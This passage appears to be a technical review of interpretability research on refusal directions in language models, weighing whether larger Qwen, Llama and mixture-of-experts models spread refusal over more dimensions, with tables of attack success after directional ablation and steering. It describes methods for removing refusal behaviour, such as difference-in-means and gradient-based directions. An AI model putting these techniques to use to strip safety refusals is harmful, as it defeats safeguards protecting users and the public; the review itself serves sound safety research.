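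The decline is compared within each model, so a judge's tendency to mark down small models for useless answers can't easily explain a faster decline in them. Such a judge would lower the scores for a one-dimensional cone as well as a five-dimensional one.

The researchers suggest that width is the reason, because a wider residual stream has room for more perpendicular directions that control refusal. Taken literally, this can't be right, because five perpendicular directions fit easily into even the smallest of these models.

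A subtler version of the width explanation is more plausible. Suppose again that a model's refusal depends on one direction w, and that each of five perpendicular directions has a fifth of its squared length along w. The other four fifths lie along other directions, and ablation also removes whatever the model stores there. A wider residual stream may have more directions that can be removed without damage. The OLMo 2 family could be used to test this, since its 13- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width. If the larger model still had the larger cone, width could not be the reason.

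Larger Qwen 2.5 models might also refuse less firmly, which would enlarge the cone without adding any refusal mechanism. The cone comparison therefore doesn't show that refusal is harder to remove from larger models. If anything, it suggests that an attacker has more directions to choose from there.

### The Qwen3 sweep

Winninger tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These are reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Winninger also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which is not a reasoning model. He ablated one, three or five directions in each model and gave it harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if the model agreed to the request and gave harmful information.

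Winninger finds the directions with an average gradient outer product. The method trains a flexible classifier f to tell activations on harmful prompts from activations on harmless ones. At each activation x, the gradient ∇f(x) points the way in which the classifier's output rises fastest. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the method averages these matrices over all n activations:

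M = (1/n) × [ ∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ ]

The eigenvalue of each eigenvector v of M is the average of (v · ∇f)², which measures how sensitive the classifier is to movement along v. The first eigenvector is the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, and the second is the most sensitive direction perpendicular to the first. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so it would give only one direction with an eigenvalue above zero, and only a curved classifier can give more.

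These eigenvectors describe what the classifier uses to recognise harmful prompts, which may differ from what the language model uses to refuse. Getting several of them is not evidence of several refusal dimensions either. Winninger starts the calculation from a matrix that already contains several directions, because one that contained a single direction would never produce a second. Only the ablation results can show whether the extra directions matter:

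| Model | No ablation | One difference-in-means direction | One direction from Winninger's method | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

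The difference-in-means direction is much less effective in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 4-billion-parameter one. Ablating five directions restores most of the effect in the 8-billion-parameter model but little of it in the 14-billion-parameter one. Winninger concludes that a single direction is insufficient from 8 billion parameters upward, and writes that the sweep "suggests" larger models encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces.

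The size of the trend depends on how often ablation is required to succeed. If it has to succeed on half of the prompts, Winninger's method needs one direction in the two smallest models, two or three in the 8-billion-parameter model, and more than five in the largest. If it has to succeed on 80%, the method needs more directions in the smallest model (four or five) than in the 4-billion-parameter one (two or three).

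The extra directions don't contribute more in larger models either. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ablating one direction leaves 27% of attacks unsuccessful, and ablating four more overcomes 78% of those failures. Ablating the extra four overcomes 83% of the remaining failures in the 4-billion-parameter model, 66% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 14% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Across the three smallest models, the effectiveness of the first direction changes more than that of the extra four. Ablating the first direction could work less well because refusal is spread over more dimensions, because the direction was poorly chosen or because the refusal signal is stronger.

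The success rate also depends heavily on how the directions are found. Winninger ran a version of the cone search on the three smaller models. Going from one direction to five raised the success rate from 76% to 79% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52% to 56% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 23% to 34% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The gain was small in all three, though largest in the 8-billion-parameter model. Five cone directions did worse in the 4-billion-parameter model (56%) than five of Winninger's own directions did in the 8-billion-parameter model (73%).

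Some of the smallest model's apparent weakness is general fragility, since ablating random directions as a control raised its attack success rate to 45%. Relative to that baseline, ablating the difference-in-means direction overcomes about 64% of the remaining refusals in the smallest model, compared with 50% in the 4-billion-parameter model, a much narrower gap than the raw success rates of 80% and 51% suggest. The control doesn't weaken the contrast with the 8-billion-parameter model, where random directions had no effect.

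### Whether the extra directions carry refusal

If refusal takes up several dimensions in larger models, the later directions should do more than make ablation more effective. Winninger tested them in two other ways, and neither test gives much support to the idea that refusal is multidimensional in these models.

Ablating only the later directions, without the first, was much less effective, so the later directions are not complete alternatives to the first. They could still carry part of the refusal signal, as b does in the toy model that refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.5.

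In the toy model, adding enough of direction b to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. In Qwen3 8B, only the first direction clearly did this, which is surprising because inducing refusal is usually the easier test.

One explanation is that the later directions help the model recognise harm without being enough to cause a refusal. Winninger's classifier learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so its training did not require it to distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction had only a weak effect in two of their three models, which fits this explanation. Winninger's prompts were also in four languages, so the classifier may need some directions only to recognise harm in each language.

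Another possibility is that the model's replies turn into nonsense before the researcher can add enough of a later direction, in which case the addition test can't show whether that direction carries refusal. Until someone resolves this, the ablation count for Qwen3 8B is best read as the number of directions this method needs, which may be higher than the number the model uses to refuse.

### Models of similar size

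Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B provide the clearest evidence against a simple effect of size. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters, and both refused almost every request before ablation. Ablating the difference-in-means direction then succeeded on 65% of prompts in the older model and 7% in the newer one. This 58-point gap is larger than the gap between Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, even though the latter is twice as large.

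The pattern continues at 14 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models, including Qwen 2.5 14B, and the success rate was at least 53% in each. Winninger got 6% in Qwen3 14B. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the gap of at least 47 points is larger than the spread of 25 to 31 points that Wan and colleagues found when eight evaluators scored the same replies.

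Other models of about this size don't need several directions either. Wang and colleagues controlled safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B with one direction. Joad and colleagues computed a single direction from a mix of all eleven of their refusal categories, and ablating it broadly suppressed refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3 8B is resistant.

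Winninger doesn't report how the Qwen3 models were post-trained, so we can't tell whether the four sizes received the same safety data, or the same amount of it. If the larger models had more thorough safety training, an effect of training would look like an effect of size. Labunets found that in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a working refusal direction first appeared during supervised fine-tuning and stayed similar through the later stages. Two models that differ in supervised fine-tuning may therefore keep different refusal directions even if the rest of their post-training is the same.

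Reasoning is another difference between the two Qwen generations. Winninger extracts directions from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has done any reasoning, but a reasoning model may not trigger a refusal until much later. The study cites earlier work in which reasoning models often detected harmful intent during the chain of thought but triggered the refusal only at the end. A direction taken from the prompt could easily miss part of the processing between the prompt and the refusal.

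Qwen3 1.7B is also a reasoning model, and one direction works well on it, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning might matter more in larger models if they are better at noticing, partway through a chain of thought, that a request is harmful. Extracting directions at several points in the chain of thought would test this, and Winninger lists it as future work.

### Small Llama models

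*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an informal write-up of experiments on seven small models, found the opposite pattern in the Llama family. Its author extracted a refusal direction from each layer and reported the highest rate at which each model complied with harmful requests after a single direction was ablated:

| Model | Highest compliance after ablating one direction |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96% |
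| Qwen 1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% |

In this comparison, one direction works much better on the largest Llama model than on the two small ones. The effect doesn't rise steadily with size, since one direction works slightly less well on the 3-billion-parameter model than on the 1-billion-parameter one. The two small models belong to the Llama 3.2 release and the large one to Llama 3.1, so training could again explain the difference. The write-up gives both training choices and scale as possible reasons.

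The author concludes that the small Llama models spread refusal over a subspace with only a few dimensions. Part of the evidence comes from comparing the refusal directions of different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from a large block of later layers are nearly the same, whereas in Llama 3.2 1B each layer's direction resembles only those of neighbouring layers.

This doesn't show that refusal has several dimensions, because a model could represent it with one direction per layer that changes gradually from layer to layer. Ablating any one layer's direction would then miss much of the signal in the others, and the model would keep refusing. The write-up also reports that some safety behaviour survived the ablation of a whole subspace, so the experiments don't establish how many directions would be enough to remove it.

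Such tests are sensitive to the choice of layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from the best layer gave 80% compliance, compared with 34% for the layer just after it and 10% for the layer just before it. A study that used a neighbouring layer could have reported that the model resists ablation of a single direction. Labunets found a similar pattern in the small OLMo 2 model, where directions from some middle layers worked best and those from early layers had almost no effect.

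Larger models usually have more layers, so a rule for choosing among them has more chances to pick the wrong one. Arditi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing each direction for its effect on refusal. Winninger chose layers by how accurately the classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts, and describes this selection as "extremely basic". A layer where harmful prompts are easy to recognise may not be one that determines whether the model refuses.

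Two results for Qwen3 1.7B give a rough idea of how much the method matters. One direction gave 96% compliance in the informal write-up and an 80% attack success rate in Winninger's formal study. Some of that difference may come from scoring, since Winninger required the reply to contain harmful information.

### The 14-billion-parameter result

Qwen3 14B matters most in the sweep for the claim about size, and its result is the hardest to interpret. Ablating one, three and five of Winninger's directions gave success rates of 6%, 17% and 19%. Refusal in this model may be spread over many more than five directions, or the method may have failed to find the right ones.

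The small gain from ablating five directions instead of three doesn't rule out that refusal is spread across many directions. If a model refuses whenever a total signal exceeds a threshold, removing part of the signal may have little effect until the total falls below the threshold and most refusals stop. Ablating ten or twenty directions might therefore work even though ablating five did not.

There are better reasons to suspect that the extraction failed. After the ablation, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score held steady. Winninger can't yet explain the drop and suggests it may be a limitation of the method. The ablation evidently removed something the model uses to answer ordinary questions but left most refusals in place, as we would expect if the directions had little to do with refusal.

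The number five is also somewhat misleading, because Winninger removes the later directions only in proportion to their eigenvalues. A model whose classifier relies mainly on one direction could therefore look resistant to the removal of all five, even if full ablation would have worked.

Winninger also grouped harmful prompts by topic and computed a difference-in-means direction for each group. Five of these directions reached 91% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 37% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 12% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The agreement between the two methods makes a simple error in one of them less likely, but is weaker evidence against a bad choice of layer, which could affect both. The cone search, which optimises directions for their effect on replies, would have been a more useful check, but Winninger lacked the computing power to run it on the 14-billion-parameter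 model.

Winninger reports addition results only for the 8-billion-parameter model. The same test on the 14-billion-parameter model would help explain why ablating the first direction did nothing. If adding that direction failed to make the model refuse harmless requests, the method had probably found the wrong direction. If adding it reliably induced refusal but ablating it still did nothing, it would be more plausible that refusal is spread across more directions.

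### Refusal spread over more attention heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) measured how refusal is spread across attention heads instead of directions. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately bring in information from earlier tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream. Frank used harmful requests and politically censored topics to look for the heads that help turn the recognition of sensitive content into a refusal.

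For each candidate head, Frank weakened the part of its output that signals sensitive content, then measured how much more likely the model became to give the answer it gives to a matched harmless prompt. The effect is in nats per token, a unit of log-probability. Four pairs of models allow a comparison of sizes within one generation:

| Family | Smaller model | Strongest head's effect | Larger model | Strongest head's effect |
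| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 1.015 | 9B | 0.129 |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B | 1.422 | 14B | 0.083 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.906 | 72B | 0.016 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.137 | 32B | 0.105 |

In every pair, the strongest head has less effect in the larger model, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. This suggests that larger models depend less on any single head, but it is weak evidence about the number of refusal directions, because many heads can write along the same direction. Suppose a small model has one head that adds 10 units along a single direction, and a large model has ten heads that each add 1 unit along a single direction. The strongest head has one tenth of the effect in the large model, but refusal has one dimension in both models, and ablating that direction would remove all 10 units in either.

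Intervening on a group of heads can reduce refusals much more than intervening on its strongest head alone. In Phi-4-mini, the smaller Phi model in the table, human raters judged all 33 replies to be refusals before any intervention. Intervening on the strongest head left 32 refusals, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8.

The decline with size is also less general than the four pairs suggest. Frank's second test replaces a head's activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on the matched harmless one. The head selected by this test accounted for a smaller share of the difference between the prompts in the larger Gemma, Phi and Qwen 2.5 models, but its share rose from 1.1% in Qwen3 8B to 3.2% in Qwen3 32B. The first test can also show an increase across generations, as when the strongest head's effect rose from 0.039 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.382 in Llama 3.3 70B.

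These measurements again differ greatly between Qwen generations. The strongest head's effect is less than a sixth as large in Qwen3 8B as in Qwen 2.5 7B, a much bigger change than the one between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. In a small test with 24 pairs of prompts, the refusal rate on political topics also changed, from 4% for Qwen 2.5 to 33% for Qwen3 and then to zero for two Qwen3.5 models.

The Qwen figures are limited evidence about safety refusals because they come from political prompts. On a broader set of 120 political prompts, Qwen3 8B refused only 9 and mostly gave evasive, slanted or factual answers to the rest. A head that steers the model toward a slanted answer may play no role in refusing harmful requests.

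## How well a single direction controls larger models

If larger models spread refusal over more dimensions, a single direction should control it less well as models grow. That happens in Llama 2, where removing or adding one direction has less effect in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models than in the smallest one. It doesn't happen in the original Qwen family, and in the newer Qwen3.5 family it happens only on some measures. Even where one direction loses some of its effect, there are simpler explanations than extra dimensions.

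### Ablation by size in Llama-2 and Qwen

Arditi and colleagues didn't set out to measure an effect of size, but their HarmBench results allow a comparison within two families. They removed one direction from each model and gave it 159 harmful requests, with and without its default system prompt. The last column shows how often the unmodified model complied when simply asked:

| Model | Ablation, no system prompt | Ablation, default system prompt | No ablation, default system prompt |
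| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% | 8.5% |

Whether a single direction controls larger models less well depends on the model family and the system prompt. In Llama-2 with the default system prompt, the success rate falls from 22.6% to 4.4% as the model grows, which looks like a strong effect of size. In Llama-2 without a system prompt, the rate drops between 7 and 13 billion parameters but does not drop further at 70 billion. In Qwen, it stays between 74% and 85% at every size, with or without the system prompt.

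Without a system prompt, ablation succeeded on 127, 97 and 100 of the 159 requests in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. With the default prompt, it succeeded on 36, 11 and 7. The differences between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are too large to be chance, but those between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models are not. If size had a smooth effect, the larger change should come from 13 to 70 billion parameters, a more than fivefold increase, since the count less than doubles from 7 to 13 billion. With only three sizes, one unusual model can create a trend, and without the 7-billion-parameter model, Llama-2's success rates would look almost as flat as Qwen's.

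### What the system prompt adds

The system prompt also affects refusal, so results that include it reflect both the prompt and the ablation. Qwen's default prompt describes the model only as a helpful assistant, without the safety instructions in Llama-2's. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the wording explains the difference by giving Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen models. The success rate was 75.5% for Qwen 7B and 78.0% for Qwen 14B, only about 4 and 6 points lower than with Qwen's own prompt.

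They then tried twelve system prompt variants on the ablated Llama-2 7B, including no system prompt at all. The success rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. On Qwen 7B, the same variants gave an average of 76.7% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Changing the system prompt can therefore easily shift Llama-2 7B's success rate by more than the 18-point gap between it and the 70-billion-parameter model under the default prompt.

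Ablation may lose more of its effect in the larger Llama-2 models because they follow the system prompt more reliably. Adding the default prompt reduces ablation's success rate to 28% of its earlier value in the 7-billion-parameter model, 11% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 7% in the largest. Wang and colleagues found that instructed refusals survive the removal of the direction for safety refusals. A stronger response to the instruction would therefore lower the success rate even if safety refusal stayed one-dimensional. One direction would then control less of a larger model's refusal because a second mechanism also produces refusals.

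An adversarial suffix optimised separately for each request worked at least as often on Llama-2 70B as on the smaller models. With the default system prompt, it succeeded 34.5% of the time on the 7B model, 28.0% on the 13B and 36.0% on the 70B. The low success rate of ablation on the 70B model is therefore probably not due to stronger safety training in general, or to a judge that is stricter with its replies.

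### A second measure for all 13 models

To select each direction, Arditi and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to begin its reply with a typical refusal word, expressed as log-odds. After they ablated the direction, the average log-odds on harmful prompts were below −4 in every model, which corresponds to a probability of less than 2%.

Between the smallest and largest model in each family, this score rose slightly in Qwen (−4.4 to −4.2) and Llama-2 (−5.3 to −4.6), rose by about 2 in Llama-3 and Gemma, and fell from −6.7 to −11.1 in Yi. These changes suggest weaker control at larger sizes in four families and clearly stronger control in Yi. I would not read much into either pattern, since the scores come from 32 prompts per model, and the researchers used those same prompts to choose the directions.

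Adding the direction to activations on harmless prompts gave refusal log-odds of 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which makes refusal almost certain, but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B, a probability of roughly 53%. In Qwen, the log-odds hardly changed between the models with 1.8 billion parameters (1.6) and 72 billion (1.9). The Llama-3 gap could come from the selection rule, which required only that the log-odds be above zero, so another direction in the 70B model may have induced refusal much better.

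### Weaker steering in larger Llama 2 models

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect of model size, using multiple-choice questions with one refusing and one complying answer. For each layer of the three Llama 2 chat models, they averaged the difference in activations between the two answers. They then added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the model's probability of choosing the refusal changed.

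The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fit it with the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the decline again lies between the two smaller models. The formula itself is not evidence of a scaling law, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three falling points like these whatever the true relationship is. Taken literally, it also predicts almost no further decline beyond 13 billion parameters.

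Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the added vector because more computation follows it. They don't attribute the decline to extra dimensions. Llama 2 has 32, 40 and 80 layers at the three sizes, so the largest model has more computation left after an addition. For example, refusal might depend on one direction in both a small and a large model, with later layers adding 4 units along it in the small model and 10 in the large one. Subtracting 3 units early on would then matter much more in the small model, although refusal has one dimension in both. Directional ablation is less affected by this problem because it removes the direction again after every layer.

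The decline could also reflect differences in how likely the models are to refuse before steering. Suppose that steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 in every model. A model that chooses the refusal 50% of the time would drop to 12%, a loss of 38 points. One that starts at 95% would drop to 72%, and one that starts at 99% would drop only to 93%, a loss of 6 points. If larger models start with higher refusal rates, they will look harder to steer on a measure like this one, even when the direction shifts their log-odds by the same amount.

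Ali and colleagues also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at all three sizes, which fits the same arithmetic. For the model that starts at 95%, raising the log-odds by 2 adds only about 4 percentage points, while lowering them by 2 subtracts 23. They explain the difference similarly, saying that reinforcement learning had already pushed these models close to maximum refusal.

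Using a fixed intervention strength is a further weakness. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) steered 50 behaviors, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that trait expression first rose and then fell as the strength increased. If the peak comes at a different strength in each model, a comparison at one strength can rank the models wrongly.

The result also may not apply to ordinary refusals, because Ali and colleagues used the method of Rimsky and colleagues, whose vector had not stopped refusals in conversation. To test dimensionality, they would have had to add a second direction and check whether it restored the effect lost in the larger models. They did not do this, so the study provides evidence of how far one vector moves a model's answers, but not of how many directions are involved.

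### The hypothesis that width makes steering easier

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that a wider residual stream lets a model represent abstract concepts as clear linear directions, which attackers can use. If so, larger models should be easier to control with one direction.

They trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of models of different widths to tell positive from negative emotional situations. The probes were clearly more accurate on held-out prompts in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. When they plotted the last layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions.

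Teo and colleagues probed for emotion rather than refusal because some of the small models had no safety-trained version, and they consider emotion about as abstract as safety. Emotion is a reasonable substitute for studying when abstract concepts become linear, but safety training may create a clear refusal direction in a model too narrow to represent emotion well. The models also came from different families and differed in parameter count and training data, so the jump near 2,000 dimensions may not be due to width.

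They add a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Imagine labelling N activations +1 or −1 by coin flips, then finding the linear function that best matches those labels. The complexity is the average quality of the match. For functions w · x whose weight vector has length at most L, a known result gives

complexity ≤ L‖X‖ / N

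where X is the matrix of activations, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the entries are normally distributed with a typical size of about 1, ‖X‖ is close to √(ND), where D is the width. Substituting this gives

complexity ≲ L√(D/N)

Increasing the width from 1,536 to 5,120 with the same number of prompts raises this bound by a factor of about 1.8. Teo and colleagues infer that a linear classifier can use more dimensions in a wider model, and that an effective steering vector should be harder to find in a narrower space.

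The bound doesn't support so strong a claim, because it limits how well a classifier can fit arbitrary labels, including meaningless ones. A classifier with more of this capacity is more likely to fit noise, so a high value usually suggests that it may do worse on new prompts. The bound is also only an upper limit, and it grows with width only if each extra coordinate adds as much variance as the others. If activations mostly stay within a small subspace, the value would be much smaller than the full width suggests.

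All of these models probably have more than enough capacity anyway. Teo and colleagues mention another standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, which is D + 1 for linear classifiers. This means they can separate some set of D + 1 points however the points are labeled. Arditi and colleagues extracted each direction from 256 prompts, far fewer than 1,536, the width of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model that Wollschläger and colleagues studied. The difference-in-means method also doesn't search for the best classifier, so a bound on that search has little bearing on it.

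The larger gap in the argument is between separating prompts and controlling replies. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that measures of vector separation did not predict how well steering worked across its 50 behaviors. An appendix by Teo and colleagues contains a similar result for refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in Qwen2 0.5B than in larger models such as Llama-2 7B, yet steering worked at least as well:

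| Model | Harmful requests refused after steering | Harmless requests refused after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 1% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 91% |
| Llama-2 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 62% |

The two Qwen2 models are the fairest comparison, and the smaller one refused fewer harmful requests after steering. The three 7-billion-parameter models differ much more from one another than the two Qwen2 models do.

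Teo and colleagues also tested defences that reduce dimensions, and they consider the success of these defences further support. Under steering, Llama-2 7B normally refused only 3% of harmful requests, but with one of the defences it refused 94%. This defence compresses part of the calculation inside one attention head per layer and leaves the residual stream at full width. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on refusals, and fine-tuning alone had raised the figure to 66%. A second defence does narrow the residual stream at one point in the network, but it raised refusal in Qwen2 7B only from 11% to 23%. The methods may be useful as defences, but the experiments don't show what would happen in a model with a different natural width.

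Width could help an attacker in a more limited way, by reducing side effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) attributes some changes in benchmark scores under steering to interference from other features in the same plane, and says smaller models are more prone to it. This is the paper's interpretation rather than something it measured, but it fits Winninger's finding that ablating random directions weakened refusal only in the smallest Qwen3 model.

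### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has a bank of alternative MLPs, called experts, where a standard transformer has one. For each token, a router picks a few of them and adds up their outputs, weighted by its confidence in each:

output = p₁ × expert₁(x) + p₂ × expert₂(x) + …

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases its parameter count without widening the residual stream or using many more parameters per token. The model can therefore grow much larger while researchers look for refusal directions in a space of the same size. But different tokens pass through different experts, so refusal might depend on several experts that each write it to the residual stream differently.

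Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that subtracting a single difference-in-means direction from the residual stream still suppresses refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. On 100 harmful requests, attack success was between 65% and 95% for every combination of model and system prompt setting. One of the three settings used a Llama-2-style safety prompt, so the sharp drop in attack success that this kind of prompt causes in Llama-2 doesn't seem to be general.

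Marbut and colleagues also computed directions from the outputs of individual experts. Steering with one expert's direction recovered 78% of the full effect on average when they chose the best place for it, but only 54% at the place where the full direction worked best. Safety-related system prompts further lowered the recovery at this fixed place. They conclude that no single unified mechanism governs refusal in these models. Their results suggest that several components contribute to refusal. But as with attention heads, these components could all write along one direction, in which case each would recover only part of the effect.

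*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that one direction still accounts for much of the refusal behavior in a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters, although some refusals persist in a few content categories.

### Eight models under the same test

Most of these comparisons cover two or three sizes. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, along with three small models from other families. They were interested in how single words affect refusal, so their direction differs from the usual one. They added a harmful word such as "bomb" to a prompt, added a neutral word such as "garden" to the same prompt, and took the difference between the two activations. With 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, they split each difference D into four parts:

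D = shared part + prompt part + word part + interaction

The shared part is the average activation shift over all prompts and words, and it served as the model's refusal direction. In Qwen3.5 4B, the average shifts for 21 of the 24 harmful words had cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.96 with this direction, so most harmful words pushed the activations in similar directions.

The length of this direction ranged from 0.90 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 42.6 in the largest. Adding a vector of one fixed length to both would have been a meaningless comparison. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by adding or subtracting the same multiple of each model's own direction. They subtracted it from prompts with an added harmful word, to see how much refusal it removed, and added it to the original prompts, to see how much it created. All changes are in percentage points:

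| Model | Refusal caused by one harmful word | Refusal removed by subtracting the direction | Refusal created by adding the direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 38 | 28 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37 | 27 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46 | 22 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 49 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 9 | 10 |

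In absolute terms, the direction has its weakest effect in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and its strongest in the 2-billion-parameter one. The effect is somewhat weaker in the two largest models, but it doesn't decline steadily with size, since it is slightly stronger at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. The smallest model's low figure is partly due to a limit of the test, because the added word caused little refusal in that model in the first place.

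The share of the word's effect that the direction can undo falls with model size. Zhang and colleagues report that subtracting the direction reversed 92% of the added refusal in the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Dividing the figures in the table gives about three quarters for the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models and about half for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models. These calculated shares are rough because the table's first column comes from a somewhat different set of prompts. The refusal direction's advantage over one of the controls also shrinks. For this control, the researchers strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did. The refusal direction removed 30 and 27 points more refusal than the control in the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only 11 points more in the two largest.

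This is the best sign in the Qwen3.5 results that one direction captures less of the relevant signal in larger models. The rest of the signal could lie along other directions that depend on the prompt or word. But Zhang and colleagues changed the activations only briefly, just before the reply began, so larger models may also have recovered more of the signal from elsewhere in the prompt. They didn't test whether a second direction would remove the remaining refusals.

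The effect again varies at least as much between model families as between sizes. Adding the direction raised refusal by 39 points in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model but by only 4 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

None of this contradicts Winninger's result for Qwen3 14B, where removing one direction left almost every refusal in place. Zhang and colleagues used prompts that the models had answered at least some of the time before the harmful word was added, and a small intervention can change the outcome in such borderline cases. Winninger's models refused nearly everything before the intervention. Running both tests on the same Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models would show whether the newer generation is easier to control with one direction or whether the results differed just because of the prompts.

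## How safety training shapes the number of dimensions

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are almost the same size, but removing one direction suppresses refusals far better in Qwen2.5, which suggests that training matters. Labunets attributes the effect of training to the repeated opening words of refusals. If this is right, the number of refusal dimensions depends partly on how varied the refusals are, which developers can change at any model size.

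### Why a repeated opening favours one direction

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a high probability to the first token of the refusal paired with each harmful prompt. If r is that token and p(r) is its probability, the loss is −log p(r). The model gets its probabilities by comparing the last layer's activation h with an output vector w for each token in its vocabulary. The gradient of the loss gives the change in h that would lower it fastest:

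push on h = w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

This is the output vector of the wanted token, minus the average of all the output vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities.

Suppose the model currently begins its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" 10%. If the training refusal begins with "I", the push is w_I − (0.1w_I + 0.9w_Sure), or 0.9(w_I − w_Sure). This formula doesn't include the prompt's topic, so requests about fraud and malware get the same push if the model predicts the same openings for both.

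To measure how varied the wanted openings are, Labunets uses a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Rows with different openings don't overlap, so the squared singular values are simply the number of refusals with each opening. The stable rank, which divides the sum of these values by the largest, is therefore

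stable rank = number of refusals / number that share the most common opening

If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33. It would still be 1.33 if the other 20 refusals had 20 different openings. With 16 equally common openings, each appears five times and the stable rank is 80/5, or 16.

The pushes on the activations are much less varied than a figure of 16 suggests, because they all subtract nearly the same average. Suppose a model would begin every reply with "Sure", and all the output vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Each of the 16 pushes is then a different output vector minus the same w_Sure, so they all move the activations away from "Sure", and their stable rank is only 32/17, or about 1.9.

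Labunets found something similar in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by pairing the same 80 harmful prompts with sets of refusals that used between one and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off, because the model's own predictions stayed the same.

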